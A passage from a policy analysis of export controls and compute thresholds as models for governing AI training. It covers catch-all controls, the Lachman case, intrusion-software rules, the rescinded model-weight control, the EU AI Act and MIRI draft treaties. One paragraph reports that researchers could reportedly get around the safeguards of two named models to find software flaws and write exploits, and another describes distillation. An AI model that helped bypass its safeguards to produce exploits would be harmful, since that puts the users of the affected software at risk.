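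The limit still controlled the fastest computers. In January 2005 the fastest, an IBM machine, reached 92 trillion operations per second, or about 28 WT, which was 37 times the limit that members adopted that December. El Capitan, the American nuclear weapons supercomputer that came into use in 2024, reaches about 840,000 WT, or 12,000 times the present limit. The limit has kept up with good servers but has fallen far behind the best machines, so those still need a licence. It is harder to tell how much military work the licences delayed. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a computer of 958 MTOPS, and by 2004 an ordinary desktop machine was much faster. Simulating a nuclear explosion also takes secret data from real tests, which computing power cannot replace.

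The two sides disagreed partly because they had different aims, as people also do over compute limits for AI. Raising the limit as commercial computers improve is the correct policy for keeping a rival's computers a few years behind. But if the aim is to deny a particular capability, such as designing a better warhead, each increase gives some of it away. The Arrangement's criteria lean towards the first aim, since they allow members to drop goods they can't control. An AI consortium would find that much harder, because if ordinary hardware became able to train a dangerous model, raising the limit would make the training legal, and keeping the limit would mean policing ordinary hardware.

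## Controls on items that no list names

A buyer who reads a control list can shop for goods just below its limits. Iraq's purchases in the 1980s showed exporting countries how much this mattered. Iraq bought machine tools, furnaces and electronics for its weapons programmes, often through front companies, and many of these goods were on no international list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had no list of dual-use goods until 1992. Suppliers could fill such orders without a licence, whether or not they guessed what the goods were for.

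Governments responded with longer lists and with catch-all controls on unlisted goods. The United States announced its version, the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, in December 1990. In 1994, the European Union included a catch-all in its first common regulation on dual-use exports. These controls resemble the general purpose criterion for chemicals, except that an exporter has to judge someone else's intentions. The law therefore has to specify how much the exporter must know before it has a duty to act.

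### Told, aware or suspicious

Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* covers unlisted goods for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and for missiles that can carry them. It also covers unlisted goods for military use in a country under an arms embargo, and unlisted parts for military equipment that was illegally exported from the EU. The article would not normally cover an unlisted lathe for a tank factory in a country under no embargo.

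The clearest trigger is a notice from the government. A European exporter needs a licence if the authorities inform it that its goods "are or may be intended" for one of these uses. The American equivalent is an "is informed" notice under Part 744 of the export regulations. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allow it to require a licence for any item when there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach military intelligence in China, Russia or several other countries. The Bureau can write to one company or publish a notice to all exporters. If the goods are already on their way when the notice arrives, the Bureau's rules require the exporter to stop until it has a licence.

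The United States used such a notice in April 2025 to require a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip. A notice takes effect at once, needs no other country's consent and leaves the recipient in little doubt that it needs a licence. But a private notice binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor can keep selling similar goods until it gets its own.

A company can also come under a catch-all because of what it knows. A European exporter that is "aware" that its goods are intended for one of the Article 4 uses must notify the authorities, who then decide whether it needs a licence. Britain has kept the same duty in its version of the EU's earlier *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009). In the United States, knowledge creates the licence requirement directly, so an exporter that ships without applying for a licence commits an offence.

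The two laws also differ in what counts as knowing. The EU regulation doesn't define "aware". The American definition, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed Decision Tool Glossary* reproduces, includes "an awareness of a high probability" as well as positive knowledge. The Bureau can infer such awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

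Each EU member state can choose to require a licence when an exporter is not aware of a forbidden use but has "grounds for suspecting" one. Suppose a trading company orders unlisted vacuum pumps, gives the address of a missile institute and refuses to say what the pumps are for. An American seller that decides not to ask any more questions risks being found to have known about the forbidden use. A European seller could argue that it was suspicious but not aware, but this would not help in a country that requires a licence on suspicion alone. Companies in different member states could therefore have different duties when they sell the same pump to the same buyer.

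The American rules vary by destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security's control on military intelligence covers every item under the Bureau's jurisdiction, even office supplies. The Bureau's more general control, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, covers all such items for Russia and Belarus but only a set list of them for China. The Bureau proposed wider military and intelligence controls in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), but more than two years later the military control for China still covered only listed items.

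Part 744 also regulates what people do, even when they export nothing. *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), forbids Americans to "support" certain weapons programmes or foreign military intelligence without a licence. Support includes any contract, service or job that they know may help. This rule is a closer model for a consortium than a rule about goods, because a consortium would reserve an activity, and the people who know how to do it can change employers.

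### The control panel for India

Many list entries name a machine and then add a catch-all for any parts or controls "specially designed" for it, so that the drafters need not list every component. The 1988 American list used the phrase more than 100 times without defining it. The best-documented dispute over its meaning was in the courts from 1993 to 2008.

*United States of America v. Walter L. Lachman* concerned a hot isostatic press, a machine that squeezes material from all sides at high temperature and can make carbon composites dense enough for ballistic missile parts. In 1988 the American control list covered presses with a chamber at least 5 inches wide, along with "specially designed" controls for them. The appeals court's opinion (Dyk, 2004) sets out the government's evidence. Fiber Materials had agreed in 1985 to sell India an 18-inch press. In January 1987 the parties changed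 the order to a 4.9-inch press, which needed no licence. On the same day the company's president signed a letter promising that the control panel and other subsystems would have spare capacity for a larger vessel.

The small press had two heating zones. The panel the company shipped with it in April 1988 could run five, but a switch turned three of them off. In 1991 the company's engineers connected the panel to a larger press from Switzerland, which didn't need an American licence.

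The jury convicted the company and its executives. The trial judge had instructed jurors that the panel could be "specially designed" for a large press even if it also worked with a small one. After the trial, the defence produced minutes of a 1975 meeting of CoCom, the Cold War export control group, in which the American delegation explained that the phrase meant equipment "used solely for a particular purpose". Former Commerce Department officials gave sworn statements supporting this narrower meaning, but two officials had sworn to the broader meaning before the trial.

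The judge then set aside the verdict. Woodlock (2003), in *United States v. Lachman*, called the defendants' conduct reprehensible but concluded that the government had used too many definitions for anyone to be certain which one applied. The appeals court reversed that decision in 2004. It held that a device is specially designed for a controlled item if its maker intentionally created it for use with that item and the two work together. Dyk reasoned that if a second, lawful use were enough to escape control, anyone could add one to a device. When the case returned to the appeals court in 2008, *US v. Walter Lachman* described the CoCom note as perhaps the defendants' strongest evidence, but the court let the convictions stand.

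The Missile Technology Control Regime uses the narrower meaning of "specially designed". Since 1991 its annex has treated equipment as specially designed for a missile only if it has "no other function or use". A production machine, for example, counts only if it can't make other types of component. The regime's absolute ban on exporting production facilities also depends on the phrase "specially designed", so a supplier could argue that a plant isn't covered because it can also make something else. The EU regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as goods "specially designed" for covert surveillance, but its article of definitions doesn't explain the phrase.

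### Catch and release

The United States adopted a general definition of "specially designed" in April 2013, effective that October. The drafters had wanted to rely less on designers' intentions. According to the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, the wider reform aimed to describe military goods without using design intent at all, but a few entries still needed the phrase. In *EAR Specially Designed Definition*, Hart, an export compliance director, objected that the Bureau wanted to be consistent with both the Lachman ruling and the missile regime, which is impossible if the two disagree.

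The definition has two steps. The first is deliberately broad and covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software "for use in or with" an item described on the control lists. Complete products and materials are covered only if their properties are "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that the entry describes. The Bureau gives the example of a garage door opener, which sends a coded signal and could conceivably set off explosives. The opener isn't specially designed for that purpose, because its range is short and its coding is simpler than detonation equipment usually requires.

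The second step releases parts that have ordinary uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) analyze the example of a company that modifies a fuel pump for a military aircraft. The pump comes from a civil aircraft already in production. The table adds two variations that follow from the definition.

| Item | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| The civil pump, reshaped only to fit the military aircraft | Caught, because it is for use in a listed aircraft | Released, because its function and performance are the same |
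| The civil pump, reshaped and made of stronger materials to pump at higher pressure | Caught | Not released as an equivalent, because its performance has changed |
| A new pump that the maker developed for both civil and military aircraft | Caught | Released, if documents from its development show both intended uses |
| A bolt that holds the pump in place | Caught | Released, because all fasteners are |

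For the first pump, the original purpose of the design doesn't matter. Even a part from a fighter is released once the same part is in a civil aircraft in production. The release for the third pump does depend on intention, but the maker must prove it with documents from the time, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts, and not from memory alone. Requiring documents avoids some of the trouble in the Lachman case, where officials gave conflicting accounts many years later, but it is harder on a company that has bought an old product line without the files.

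A company can also ask the government to rule that a part isn't specially designed, which requires the Commerce, Defense and State departments to agree. The definition is more precise than the old undefined phrase, but it takes more work to apply. The Bureau warns that exporters may have to analyze one part three times, once under the State Department's version of the definition and twice under its own.

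### The May 2025 guidance on AI training

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau applied its catch-all controls to AI training. The advanced chips involved were already on the American list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added a warning about what customers do with them. It describes three activities that may require a licence:

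- exporting chips to a data centre operator, or to anyone else, knowing that the operator will use them to train models for companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo;
- transferring chips that are already abroad for the same purpose;
- as an American, providing support or services that may assist such training.

In each case the catch-all applies only if the person also knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The usual broad definition of knowledge applies, and companies may not "self-blind" to avoid the requirement. Violators risk civil or criminal penalties. The Bureau also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for training such models even if they broke no American rule.

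This rule is the nearest existing catch-all for AI training, but it has no compute threshold and selects very different training runs from those in the consortium proposals. A small model for a weapons laboratory could require a licence, while an enormous one for a Chinese online shop would not, at least under this rule. MAGIC's limit would permit the small model and ban the enormous one.

It is difficult to apply because a model is used after it is trained. A company can train a general-purpose model for office work and sell it to an intelligence agency a year later. During training, the data centre operator may know little beyond who the customer is and how many chips it has rented. Several law firms therefore focused on what the government might infer from those facts. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* warned that the statement put operators on notice about Chinese customers,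 which might allow the Bureau to impute knowledge to them in some cases. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* expected future cases to rely on the "high probability" part of the definition of knowledge. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* added that companies that failed to check their customers might face heavier penalties.

WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) describes the statement as communicating the Bureau's enforcement posture. The statement interprets rules in Part 744, so withdrawing it would not remove the duties themselves. The provision on Americans' support for military intelligence was still in force in August 2026, according to the eCFR. The statement matters less for the largest data centres now that they are subject to the Bureau's rule on remote access, which took effect on 19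 November 2026 and applies whether or not the models have a military use. The catch-all is still important below that rule's threshold and for people who provide services instead of chips.

### Speed, and what it costs

Catch-alls cover new items without an amendment, which is a considerable advantage when changing a list requires every member's consent, including Russia's. They can also help governments decide what to list next. The EU's 2021 regulation added a catch-all for surveillance goods that might be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If all member states agree that a type of transaction needs a licence, the European Commission publishes the details, and member states must consider proposing the items to the international regimes.

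In October 2022 the United States used its power to "inform" to notify all Americans at once that they needed a licence to help certain Chinese chip factories. The current text of the rule includes a detailed list of chipmaking equipment that requires a licence whatever its end use.

The same notice shows how such rules can stop lawful work. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American employees not to serve any customers in China while it worked out which factories the rule covered. This was sensible because the penalties for a mistake were severe and pausing did ASML comparatively little harm. The Bureau later exempted most Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, as well as clerical work such as arranging shipments.

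Enforcement is hard to assess from outside because there are few public figures on how often governments invoke catch-alls, and individual notices are usually private. An EU government that imposes a licence requirement under Article 4 should tell the other members, but it may decide not to if the case is too sensitive. A company may also turn down an order without leaving any record, whether the item was a centrifuge part or an ordinary pump. Even a complete count of notices would therefore show only part of a catch-all's effect.

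### Criminal penalties under a vague rule

American courts will not enforce a criminal law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or that it invites arbitrary enforcement. Woodlock relied on both grounds in the Lachman case. The 2013 definition has not ended such challenges. Prosecutors accused Quadrant Magnetics, a Kentucky company, of sending about 70 technical drawings to China without a licence. According to Trade Law Daily's *Defendants in Criminal Case Argue ITAR Specially Designed Provision Unconstitutionally Vague* (2024), the company challenged the State Department's version of the release for parts with commercial equivalents as too vague. It argued that similar magnets had been widespread for decades, so looking for an equivalent was a "guessing game".

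No court settled the point. The judge denied motions to dismiss the case in July 2024 (JD Supra, *District Court Rejects Challenges*). In February 2025 he found that the vagueness claim needed more examination at trial (Briseño, 2025, *Magnetics Co. Loses Constitutional Grounds Dismissal Bid*). The trial ended in a mistrial the next month because the government had withheld documents (Wilson, 2025, *Mistrial Declared In Magnet Co. Export Control Violation Case*). The company then agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and admitted breaking the arms export rules (*Quadrant Magnetics LLC Plea Agreement*, 2026).

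Courts have usually answered the objection by pointing to the defendant's state of mind. A magistrate judge in the Western District of Wisconsin (2008) considered someone who unwittingly exports a riflescope built to military specifications, and replied that prosecutors must prove the defendant's knowledge. The Lachman jury heard that good faith was a defence, even for a mistaken or careless defendant. This protects people who are honestly confused, but it does less for a company that has noticed some warning signs and must guess whether they add up to a "high probability".

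The other usual reply is that exporters can ask first. Dyk noted that the rule applied to sophisticated businesses that consult lawyers anyway and can get an official interpretation. Public written guidance, such as the fuel pump example, also helps. But Woodlock had described the Commerce Department's advisory opinions as non-binding and confidential, so an opinion doesn't fully protect the company that requested it, and its competitors can't learn from it. Informal advice offers even less protection, since the appeals court gave no weight to what officials had told exporters at industry seminars. An AI consortium could publish its rulings with trade secrets removed, but it would have to issue them quickly, because developers need an answer before they start training.

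## Listing software and AI model weights

Export laws cover software and technology as well as goods. Technology here means the information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, and an engineer can export it by sending an email or explaining it to a foreign colleague. The information usually relates to a listed machine or material, but two recent entries mainly targeted something intangible. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement listed tools and know-how for breaking into computers, but they had to rewrite the entry after four years. In January 2025 the United States listed the weights of the largest AI models, then dropped the entry before anyone had to comply.

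### Tools for breaking into computers

Privacy advocates had supported the 2013 entry because they wanted to keep spyware away from repressive governments. Members first defined "intrusion software". To meet the definition, a program must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also extract or alter data, or change another program's normal execution path so that it runs instructions from outside.

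Members controlled the systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. They didn't control intrusion software itself, because every piece of it is different and anyone who took an infected laptop abroad might then have committed an export offence. The digital rights group Access Now blames the confusion that followed partly on this separation between the definition of intrusion software and the controls.

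The controls caused problems because security researchers do much the same things as attackers. To prove that a flaw in a program is serious, a researcher writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to run chosen instructions, often after getting past the device's protections. Such code fits the definition of intrusion software almost exactly. The exploit itself was not controlled, but an explanation of how to write it could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Experts who had taken part in the negotiations told the law and security site Just Security that they had meant to curb the trade in systems such as large commercial surveillance programs and leave researchers' exploits alone, but the text they had agreed on went further.

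### The 2015 draft and the 2017 exemptions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed an American version that May. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, with few exemptions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*. Each application would have needed a letter describing the product's technical capabilities. Pillsbury warned in *Strict Controls Proposed on the Export of Cybersecurity Items* that the draft would restrict even tools that companies buy to test their own networks.

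Delay was a serious problem, because attackers may already be using a flaw while its discoverer waits for a licence. Security companies also have staff in many countries, who would have needed licences to discuss their work with one another. The exemption for published information made matters worse, because a researcher could have posted the details of an exploit online, where criminals could read them, without a licence, but might have needed one to warn a German software company privately. Responsible researchers normally tell the maker first and publish once there is a fix.

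The Bureau never adopted the draft. The United States went back to the other members, and in December 2017 they agreed by consensus to narrow the entry. The controls on technology no longer apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response means exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack. Members also narrowed the broad phrase about communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". The United States put the revised entry into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

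*The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015) traces the problem to the attempt to define a capability without reference to anyone's intent. Bratus argues that such definitions fail for software, although they avoid arguments about motives and export control relies on them heavily. They work tolerably for uranium because hardly anyone needs 90 percent enrichment for a peaceful purpose, so the enrichment level is strong evidence of the purpose. Changing a program's normal execution path is weak evidence, because testers, antivirus programs and engineers repairing a running system do it as well as attackers.

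The 2017 exemptions reintroduced purpose as a criterion. They depend on who receives the information and what the recipient is supposed to do with it, so a researcher who sells the same details to a spyware company gets no exemption. A consortium that defined its reserved activity by function would probably face the same problem. A ban on training models "to improve AI software", for example, would cover many ordinary coding assistants unless it also had a test of purpose or scale.

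### Model weights above $10^{26}$ operations

The American control on model weights was based on the amount of computation used in training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created entry 4E091, which covered models trained with $10^{26}$ operations or more and applied to their weights and any other values learned in training. It was the first export control on AI model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The total included operations used in post-training but not those used to collect and prepare data. A company that fine-tuned another developer's model therefore had to count the operations already used to train it, unless the original weights were public.

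The Bureau called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It chose $10^{26}$ operations for two reasons. Weights of smaller models were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered similar models, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts also agreed that the next generation of models would make dangerous activities significantly easier. The Bureau thus expected one number to mark both the commercial frontier and the start of serious danger. The two were close together in January 2025, but there was no particular reason to expect them to stay so.

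Exporters needed a licence for every country. The Bureau would presume approval for 18 partner countries and denial everywhere else. However, companies based in the United States or a partner country could take weights to most other places without a licence if they met security conditions. The control also covered foreign models trained on chips subject to American export law. Customers could still use a model over the internet, because the weights stay on the developer's computers and only the answers are sent to the customer.

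### The exemption for open models

The entry excluded all published weights, so anyone could release a model of any size. The Bureau knew of no open model above $10^{26}$ operations, and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the moment. Small companies and independent safety researchers depended on these models. But the exclusion had the same odd result as the intrusion software rule. A developer might need a licence, which the government would probably refuse, to store unpublished weights in a guarded data centre, but would need none to put equally powerful weights on a public website. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that this left most open development outside the control, even though no government can restrict weights effectively once they are public.

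A further clause released closed models that were no better than the best open one. Let $C_{\text{open}}$ be the compute needed to train a model as capable as the best published model, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. The limit $L$ for closed models, and the amount $A$ of further training that anyone could give a published model without bringing it under control, were then:

$$L = \max(10^{26},\ C_{\text{open}}), \qquad A = \max(2 \times 10^{25},\ 0.25\,C_{\text{open}})$$

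No open model was above $10^{26}$ operations, so the limit stayed there. If somebody published a model that took $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations to match, the limit would rise to $4 \times 10^{26}$ and the allowance for further training to $10^{26}$.

The Bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free, which makes sense for an export control. The clause also kept the limit up to date, since the limit would rise whenever a better open model came out. But any developer, including a Chinese company, could raise the American limit by publishing a strong model, and the limit could hardly come down again, because nobody can unpublish weights. If the open model turned out to be dangerous, the clause would already have freed closed models of similar strength from control.

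The clause was also hard to apply. The compute "needed" to match a model depends on who is training, since a company with better algorithms needs less. The clause compared overall scores on general benchmarks, which may miss the ability that matters most. A closed model could be far better than any open one at breaking into computers and still fall under the limit. Developers could classify their own models or ask the Bureau, with technical opinions from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

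A clause like this would be self-defeating for an exclusive consortium, because if one forbidden model leaked onto the internet, everyone else could legally train models just as powerful.

### Rescission in May 2025

Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the government announced that it would rescind the whole framework and not enforce it in the meantime. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the framework would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The Bureau gave no separate reason for dropping the control on weights, so the rescission provides little evidence about whether the $10^{26}$ limit or the clause on open models would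 have worked.

The Bureau promised a replacement. Its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips removed entry 4E091 from the list (Morrison Foerster), but no new entry for weights had appeared by early December. The government has a framework for advanced models under an executive order of June 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes this framework as a de facto licensing system. As of October, the government had not published the framework, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

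### A licence requirement for two named models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department controlled two AI models without adding them to a control list. It sent the AI company Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice allowed under Part 744 of the export regulations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Another company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write working exploits. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

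On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models, according to Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Like the earlier notice about Nvidia's H20, the letter was quick and clear, but it gave other developers no criterion for judging whether their next model would prompt a similar letter. Members of Congress asked whether the department meant to apply the control generally and, if so, whether it would follow the usual public rulemaking process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau could identify the technical parameters that concern it and publish them in a temporary category of the control list.

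It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The Bureau advised companies in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software generally does not, if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer who types a question never sees the weights. The government could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. But export law already exempts a similar case. Releasing a program's machine-readable code to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded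 its powers.

### Public information and basic research

The exemption for published weights followed a much older principle. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015) opens with general notes on technology and software, under which members do not control technology or software in the public domain, meaning that its owner has made it available without restricting its further spread. Copyright alone doesn't count as a restriction. Members also do not control basic scientific research, which is work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles rather than for a practical purpose.

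There are good reasons for both exemptions. Requiring a licence for something in every university library would accomplish nothing, and scientists need to talk to colleagues abroad. In the United States, free speech is a further reason. Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include free speech protections anyway.

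Much AI research would not qualify as basic research because it has an obvious practical purpose, such as making training faster. But researchers can publish their results, and the public domain exemption then applies. Together, the two exemptions leave nearly all open AI research uncontrolled.

Publishing research weakens limits on AI training compute more than it weakens controls on physical weapons. Someone who reads how centrifuges work still needs uranium, special steel and years of engineering. But a published training method can directly weaken a compute limit, because it lets developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, and no government can recall the paper. This is why some draft treaties would restrict research on algorithms as well as large training runs.

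Weights are also much easier to steal than uranium or nerve agent. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can send it abroad in a little over two hours. Inspectors can discover a theft of uranium by weighing what is left, but a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The Bureau had this in mind when it adopted a presumption of denial for weights, warning that a terrorist group that obtained them once might have the model's full abilities permanently, and that further copies would be hard to stop.

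### Scarce chips and guarded weights

The Bureau nevertheless thought it could control the largest models, because a rival who knows everything about a model's design still needs either the weights or the means to train new ones. About 32,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would need three months to perform $10^{26}$ operations. Governments can track purchases on that scale, and published papers are of limited use to someone who can't buy that many chips.

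This reply is strong for training, and it supports the consortium proposals' focus on chips. It is much weaker once the weights exist. The terabyte model above would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, so two ordinary eight-chip servers could run a stolen copy. Chip controls that make a model very hard to train may therefore do almost nothing to stop someone from running it.

The second protection is the developer's own security. The Bureau believed that companies guarded the most advanced closed weights carefully, and Vagle agrees that leading American companies have traditionally kept their weights private. But open models are becoming more popular, and a company can change its policy or have its weights stolen. Distillation doesn't require access to the weights. A developer can question a model as any customer would and train an imitation on the answers, though the training still requires chips.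 Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract capabilities from its models by querying them systematically.

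## Training-compute limits in AI law and draft treaties

Laws in the European Union, California and New York use training compute to determine which AI developers must do extra reporting and safety work, but none of them bans training a model. Two draft treaties connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI, would set much lower limits and ban training above them.

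### Why drafters count operations

A developer can estimate the total before training starts. For an ordinary language model it is roughly:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

$N$ is the number of weights that the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), and $D$ is the number of tokens in training. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weight. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The company chose both numbers, so it could calculate the total well in advance.

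An inspector can check a company's estimate of its training compute against its hardware. If a company declares $10^{23}$ operations but has kept 10,000 H100s busy for a month, it would have to explain the difference, because those chips would have performed far more operations than that.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* accepts that the link between compute and capability is only rough, since better data or algorithms can make a smaller run produce the better model. MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but its example agreement limits training operations because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

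### Thresholds in law

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

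A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act. These include the number of weights, the size and quality of the data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and the number of users. Another criterion is reach in the EU market, which a model is presumed to meet once 10,000 registered business users have access.

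The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. These could justify raising the number if the aim is to mark the most advanced models, or lowering it if the aim is to mark a fixed level of ability. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement, about 30 models had passed $10^{25}$ by 2025, so the threshold no longer covers only a few leading models.

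Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider with its own duties under the Act only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but seems to have left the $10^{25}$ figure unchanged. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, but following the code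 does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher. The table gives the two state laws, as enacted, beside the European one.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than $10^{25}$, as a presumption | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
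| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than $10^{26}$ | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | The legislature, with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | More than $10^{26}$, with a revenue test like California's | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | The legislature |

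The revenue test exempts small companies from some of the paperwork, even if their models are as large as anyone's. This is sensible in a reporting law, but it would be a loophole in a ban, because a dangerous model is no safer when a company with little revenue develops it.

### Two drafts of a treaty

The earlier of the two drafts, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who argue that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. MIRI's Technical Governance Team revised the text in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the revision, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, as an agreement led by the United States and China, and treat their numbers as guesses for negotiators to improve.

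Both drafts ban any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP would need no permission. The drafts also ban post-training above $10^{23}$ FLOP, and count all further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above $10^{24}$ FLOP, many with published weights. No treaty could stop people from using those models, but it might stop people from making them much stronger.

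For runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ the drafts differ, as they do over who governs the whole arrangement.

| | Book version | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones | The United States and China, which may admit others |
| How it decides | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Runs from $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Developers report the run to a new agency, and 30 days' silence counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing, at the training site |
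| Methods allowed in those runs | No approved list | Only techniques on an approved list |
| Carve-outs | Two-thirds vote of the council | A technical body grants them, unless either country vetoes |

In practice, the rule in the book version is a licence requirement with approval as the default, although the notes describe it as reporting without approval. The agency can extend the 30 days as often as it likes and can refuse a run if it doesn't get enough access to the data. Only a member state can appeal against an excessive delay, so a developer could not simply go ahead and would have to persuade its government to appeal.

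The paper's version is a much stricter licence. The developer must submit all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors may not take data away, but the technical body can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It can also order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. Either country's inspectors may withhold approval, and the text sets no grounds for refusal. An American or Chinese company training a mid-sized model would therefore need consent from officials of the other country, where its main competitors are based. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they assume the two governments do not trust each other.

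Both drafts also provide that any unauthorised development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An inspector who found an illegal training run would not have to prove its purpose, much as the 1946 consultants wanted any unauthorised uranium mine to be a violation in itself.

Both drafts halt frontier training for everyone, including the states on the council, rather than reserving it to a privileged body. But Scher and colleagues mention a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, so a treaty like theirs might come before a consortium.

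### Sixteen chips for two years

A limit on training runs is hard to enforce if anyone can own a large cluster in private. Both drafts therefore require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to move into declared, monitored facilities. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. This definition covers buyers who link small legal machines together, which the old limits on exported computers could not do.

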